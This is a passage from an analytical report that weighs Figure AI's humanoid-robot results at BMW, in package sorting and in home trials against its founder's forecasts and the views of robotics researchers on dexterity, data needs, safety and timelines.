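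Those totals match BMW's description of one robot at a time. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for a single machine. The robot loaded three parts in each cycle, so 90,000 parts means about 30,000 cycles, one for each of the 30,000 cars that Figure mentions. That averages one cycle every 150 seconds, although the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. The published figures don't explain the gap, which could come from pauses in the line or from the robot.

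Figure aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. It published these targets but not the rates it achieved, which would be better evidence than the number of cars of whether the robot was worth having. It identified the forearm as the part that failed most often and redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03. Adcock had said in 2024 that Figure 02 could do a wide range of manual tasks, but it did only one of them at BMW before Figure retired it.

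Salvador notes that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, which would be hard to do in a family's home. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced a new project with Figure 03 and described the earlier work as a successful pilot. The new task is harder because parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to sort them into a trolley for the assembly line. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and doesn't report the robot's hours or output.

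A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the aim for now was to validate the task and gain experience, and BMW gave no target for the number of robots. The robot runs for four or five hours on a charge, after which a second one can take over. BMW gave Figure this more difficult job after most of a year's experience with its robots, which counts in Figure's favour. But BMW still presents this as a test, and it chose another company's wheeled robot for its first humanoid pilot in Europe.

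### Sorting packages

Figure does not seem to have published comparable results for any other named customer, but it has a longer record of a robot at work from its own demonstration. In February 2025, Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* presented package handling as a commercial use. In May 2026, the company began a livestream of Figure 03 robots sorting packages, which it had planned to run for eight hours.

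The stream lasted more than a week. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reported that the robots sorted more than 100,000 packages in the first 81 hours, with nobody controlling them remotely. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) put the total at about 249,560 after 200 hours.

Three robots took part, but together they averaged one package every 2.9 seconds, which is close to the speed of a single robot. In a ten-hour race that Figure held against an intern, one robot averaged 2.83 seconds per package and the intern 2.79, according to Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours*. So the three robots probably took turns at one station.

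This is good evidence of stamina and of near-human speed at one repetitive task, but weaker evidence that a warehouse should buy the robots. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* cautions that the results come from Figure's own stream, and a roboticist cited by Machine Herald considered the demo more of a "science project" than commercial proof. A buyer would also want to know how many packages the robots got wrong and the cost of sorting each package.

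The stream also doesn't show that the robots could do the same job elsewhere. As 华尔街见闻 points out, Helix 02 had learned from data collected where the robots would work. The robots didn't have that advantage in the 30-home trial, where they failed 44% of the time at chores with time limits of 15 minutes or less.

### What a video can show

The public sees Figure's robots mostly in short films. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed in under two minutes. The robots therefore have the strength, dexterity and control to do these tasks at least once, but viewers can't tell how many attempts came first or how well the robots would do in a different bedroom. When Figure tested a single robot with a newer model on making beds in homes new to the robot, a third of the attempts failed.

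In November 2026, Figure made a clip with an apple in response to Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid. Such a clip can show that a robot is able to do a task, but not how often it fails. Epoch AI, a research group, advises against assuming that a skill will transfer to new settings unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

Longer footage is better evidence, and Adcock posted four hours of video from the rented homes alongside the September results. But that averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the video must be either a selection of the footage or sped up.

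### How the forecasts have turned out

The number of robots Figure has built is easily confused with the number it has deployed with customers and the number doing paid work. Automotive Logistics gives 12,000 robots a year as the capacity of Figure's factory, not its actual output. At BMW in 2025, Figure had one robot working at a time. Paid work is the hardest to judge because Figure and BMW have not disclosed the financial terms of their agreement. The robots in the livestream and the rented homes were part of Figure's own tests.

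| Forecast | Due | Score in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, very small pilot | May 2025 | Met | Several weeks at BMW in 2024 |
| Useful paid work at very low volume | 2024 or 2025 | Partly met | Production work at BMW from spring 2025, in a car plant instead of a warehouse; payment unknown |
| First tests in homes | 2025 | Partly met | Home tests have taken place, but the first with published results came in September 2026 |
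| Several days of unsupervised work in unseen homes | End of 2026 | Not yet due, likely to be missed | 56% success on single chores |
| Several hours of chores in any home | Mid-May 2027 | Not yet due | Same trial |
| Long hours of housework on spoken request | End of the decade | Not yet due | Same trial |
| 10 billion humanoids | 2040 | Not yet due | Figure's factory can make 12,000 a year |
| A personal humanoid that everybody wants | About 2043 | Not yet due | No household sales yet |

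Adcock's early, cautious forecasts about industry were his most accurate. In 2023 he expected a tiny pilot and then a little useful work, which is roughly what happened at BMW. It is less certain whether he was right about home tests. Lifeboat's *Figure sets humanoid robot home trials after shunning OpenAI brain* repeats his plan for early home tests of Figure 02 in late 2025. He meant his own house and those of his engineers, so some tests may have happened on time without published results.

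Adcock's prediction for 2026 was long unsupervised work in unfamiliar homes. Figure has demonstrated more than a week of work at a sorting station and short chores in unfamiliar homes, but it has not yet published a test of long unsupervised work in an unfamiliar home. Less than a month of 2026 remains.

Figure's production plans fall far short of the pace needed to reach 10 billion humanoids by 2040. The company told Automotive Logistics that it expected to make 100,000 a year within four years. Even if ten companies did the same, the world would make only a million a year in 2030.

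Adcock's hope that robots will do several hours of chores in any home by mid-May will be the easiest of his claims to check, if Figure publishes its failures as it did in September. For a robot to have a 90% chance of finishing ten chores in a row without retries, Figure would have to cut the failure rate on each chore from 44% to about 1% in eight months.

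## What robotics researchers expect, and why

The broadest recent assessment of what robots can do is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It rates 14 tasks by how far the best robot of any shape had got with each, but gives no dates for future progress. A donation funded the work, and neither author has an obvious commercial stake in the findings.

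| Stage in February 2026 | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses | Underwater inspection |
| Pilots | None | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
| Serious limits even in the lab | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants, connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | None |
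| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture | None |

None of the six household tasks had reached even a pilot. Robots get around better than they handle things because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but a hand that far off would miss a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that its success rates are above 99%. The job is simple, and the company can arrange the building around the robot.

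Robotics researchers consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, which means carrying a skill over to new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. A warehouse robot can often do without it, but a home robot needs it because people buy new pans and move the furniture. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed inspection, but towels are much alike. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in folding 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans, and they also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Speed matters less, because a robot that works while its owner is out can take five times as long as a person and still be useful.

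At the time, Figure's robots took about four times as long as a worker to sort packages. They could load a dishwasher, though not with cutlery, and Figure hadn't shown them doing it in an unfamiliar kitchen. The company has since made progress. Its robots sorted packages at near-human speed in May and worked in unfamiliar homes in the September trial. But their 56% success rate in that trial is well short of the 90% that Rivière and Denain think would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000 a robot.

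### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Rodney Brooks, who argued in the 1990s that AI should start with bodies, is now one of the harshest critics of humanoid companies. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. He named Figure and Tesla because both were training robots on video of people doing things with their hands.

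Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, all successes of machine learning, learn from enormous datasets, but only after engineers have put the raw signal into a form that suits learning. Speech software, for example, splits sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work on compressing telephone calls. People have long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, so they know which parts of those signals matter. They have no comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

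Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's lab at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She still lights the match, so the video is evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but not that the task is impossible without it.

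Some of the best evidence against Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robot company Robust.AI. Holson proposed 15 challenges for humanoids and expected some of them to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no force sensors, then turned a key and spread peanut butter. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators". The robots were still unreliable, succeeding about 52% of the time on average across his challenges, according to Rivière and Denain. They had also learned from people operating them remotely, so the result is relevant to whether a robot needs touch, but much less so to whether it can learn from recordings of people.

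Figure 03 has touch sensors and cameras in its palms. Figure says they let Helix 02 pick out single pills and push measured doses from a syringe. However, a video for Index shows what a person's hands do but not how hard they press, so the robot has to learn force from other data.

Several researchers from companies that build humanoids or their AI agree with part of Brooks's diagnosis. A reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether those companies' flagship humanoids could handle any door or staircase. Both said not yet. Kuindersma thought useful humanoids would have to control force directly instead of just moving between positions. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised by how much robots could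 do with position data alone, but she thought even an internet-sized supply of it would probably not be enough.

The researchers disagree on the solution. Russ Tedrake of MIT favours collecting large amounts of data and pretraining large models, which is roughly Adcock's plan. Frank Park, who wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics*, told the magazine that the vision-language-action design is "doomed to fail".

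Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicted that the dexterity of robots ready for deployment "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Some of his objections to the promises of humanoid companies' chief executives don't apply to Figure. He wrote that the companies' robots had done no practical work, but one of Figure's had spent much of 2025 loading parts at BMW. He put battery life at minutes, but Figure 03 runs for four or five hours. These mistakes don't disprove his forecast about profitable deployment, since neither Figure nor BMW has said whether the work made money.

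### Falling robots

Brooks also thinks that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near. Most balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and in a fall those legs can swing hard into whatever is beside them. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times (2³) as much, and Brooks estimates that the energy involved rises at least eightfold. The energy of the fall itself rises about 16-fold, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. So if people can safely stand beside a half-size humanoid, that is poor evidence that a full-size one is safe. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size robot when it walks, and few bedrooms are large enough for that.

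Industrial robots have an emergency stop that cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall over when its power is cut. Many manufacturers now build lighter robots, Brooks notes, but a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed. Figure's "Never Fall" programme is meant to make falls rarer, but it doesn't reduce the impact of the falls that still happen.

Brooks has also predicted since 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, would not be on sale before 2030 or affordable before 2035. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that even those dates might be too early because no lab had demonstrated the ability. He dismissed humanoid videos as theatre filmed on movie sets. Figure ran a trial in real homes about two months later, which partly answers his criticism, but none of its three chores tested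 the robot on stairs.

Brooks knows the market well, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He also has a stake in the argument, because another of his companies, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated the size of the data shortage that Adcock describes. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models. Robot training data has to combine video with the commands that moved the robot, and the largest such dataset reported at the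 time held about one year's worth. Many people and robots working in parallel had collected it in less than a year. If collection continued at roughly one year of data per year, a robot dataset would take 100,000 years to reach the same size.

This compares dataset sizes, and Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. The calculation assumes that nobody finds a faster way to collect data and that a robot needs as much of it as a chatbot, though it could need far more or far less.

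He doubts two possible shortcuts, simulation and YouTube videos. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but a robot that carries a glass safely in simulation may drop a real one because of a tiny error in the simulated friction or contact. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover the precise movements of fingers and objects from it.

Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work sooner by combining learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering". By this he means step-by-step methods, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one part at a time. The robots would then collect data as they worked and use it to learn related skills. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the package sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. At that rate, collecting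 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, so his proposal works only if vastly more robots are put to work.

Figure collects recordings of people far faster than that. Index reportedly gains 35 minutes of human experience per second, or 2,100 years every year. At a constant rate, it would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years.

The rate is already rising. It was 30 minutes per second when Figure introduced Index, from more than 44,000 people contributing each week. If the rate doubled every year, Index would reach 100,000 years in five or six years instead of 48.

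But an hour of human video is probably worth less to a robot than an hour of robot data, which would lengthen the estimate. A recording of someone folding a towel contains no motor commands, and the person's hands differ slightly from the robot's. Adcock accepted a version of this point in February, when he said that training data had to match what Helix senses and the movements it can make. TBPN Digest takes this to rule out generic recordings of people. If ten hours of human video were worth one hour of robot data, the 48 years would become 480 at a constant rate, or eight or nine if the rate doubled every year.

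That ratio of ten to one is only an illustration. The September trial shows that human recordings have some value. Another sign is 华尔街见闻's report that Helix 2.5, using half as much data for the task, matched the success rate of a Helix 02 model, even though the older model had been trained where Figure tested it. Neither result shows how many hours of video can replace an hour of robot data, and the forecast depends heavily on that number.

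### The case for 2030

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is much more hopeful than Brooks. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine was reluctant to name a year but gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030. He meant a robot whose owner could tell it once to have dinner ready at six and do the laundry on Saturdays, and which would then carry on for six months or a year.

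He hoped that in one or two years a robot would do one useful job well enough for people who wanted it done. After that he expects a "flywheel", in which robots improve by learning from their work. A robot can detect that it has folded a shirt badly and try again, whereas a chatbot may get no signal that its answer was wrong. People working alongside a robot can also correct it in plain words, which Physical Intelligence found useful in training an earlier model. Language models can supply common sense, such as what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign.

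Patel objected that self-driving cars had looked close in 2009 but took much longer. Levine replied that machines now perceive the world far better than they did then, and that robots can start with safer jobs, just as parents will let a child practise washing dishes alone but not driving. He said his date depended on some luck, among other things, and declined to estimate how much of the world's physical work robots could do by that date.

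Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was at least as optimistic in March 2025. He told journalists that the remaining gap was "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Nvidia profits from spending on AI for robots. Some people who run robot companies are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. The comparison is more persuasive because Dogrusoz has a financial reason to say the opposite.

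### Adcock's reply

In March 2026 Adcock disputed that humanoids were still two to four years from being useful in the real world. According to TBPN Digest, he said that Figure's robots already worked full shifts around the clock without human control. He sees the shortage of data and computing power as the remaining problem.

The shifts are good evidence that humanoids can do a long day's work. But a robot sorting packages all night doesn't contradict Levine's 2030 date, which is for running a household, or Brooks's forecast, which is about profit and dexterity. Like Goldberg and Levine, Adcock thinks robots need much more data. Brooks and Kuindersma disagree with him because they think the data lacks something the robots need.

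| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adcock | Several hours of chores in any home | About mid-May 2027, no promise | Founder and chief executive of Figure |
| Levine, to Patel | One useful job, done well enough for real users | Hoped for by 2026 or 2027 | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
| Levine, to Patel | Running a household without help | 2030 (median) | Same |
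| Brooks | A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | 2030 at the earliest | Co-founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots |
| Brooks | Profitable use of humanoids with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | Same |
| Goldberg | General-purpose robots | "Eventually" | Co-founder of Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics |

These are the views of a few prominent people, and they don't show what a typical roboticist expects.

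### Facts, definitions and dates

Adcock and Brooks disagree about whether a robot can become dexterous by learning mainly from video. Brooks's example of reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out the right object would be a good test, because a camera outside the bag wouldn't help. They also disagree about whether a full-size walking robot can be safe beside people. Records of falls and injuries would help settle that if companies published them.

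Part of the dispute is about what "general-purpose" means. Adcock's next milestone is several hours of chores, while Levine wants months of housekeeping. Brooks judges humanoid companies by whether their robots can do everything a person can do by hand, because that is the companies' reason for building robots in human shape. Adcock could therefore meet his date next May and still not have a general-purpose robot by Brooks's standard. The meaning of "humanoid" may change too. Brooks expects plenty of robots to be called humanoids in 15 years, many of them with wheels and simple grippers.

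Goldberg disagrees with Adcock mostly about dates, since he accepts that learning from data will one day produce general-purpose robots. Levine's date is 2030 and Adcock's is 2027, but their views are closer than those dates suggest because Levine's is for a much harder job.

Adcock and robotics researchers differ most over how fast robots will spread once they work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that new hardware usually takes decades to reach mass use. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway in 1987, and Waymo, the US leader, now has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. Humanoids would have to spread much faster than that to reach Adcock's 10 billion by 2040, even if the first one able to clean any home arrived next spring.
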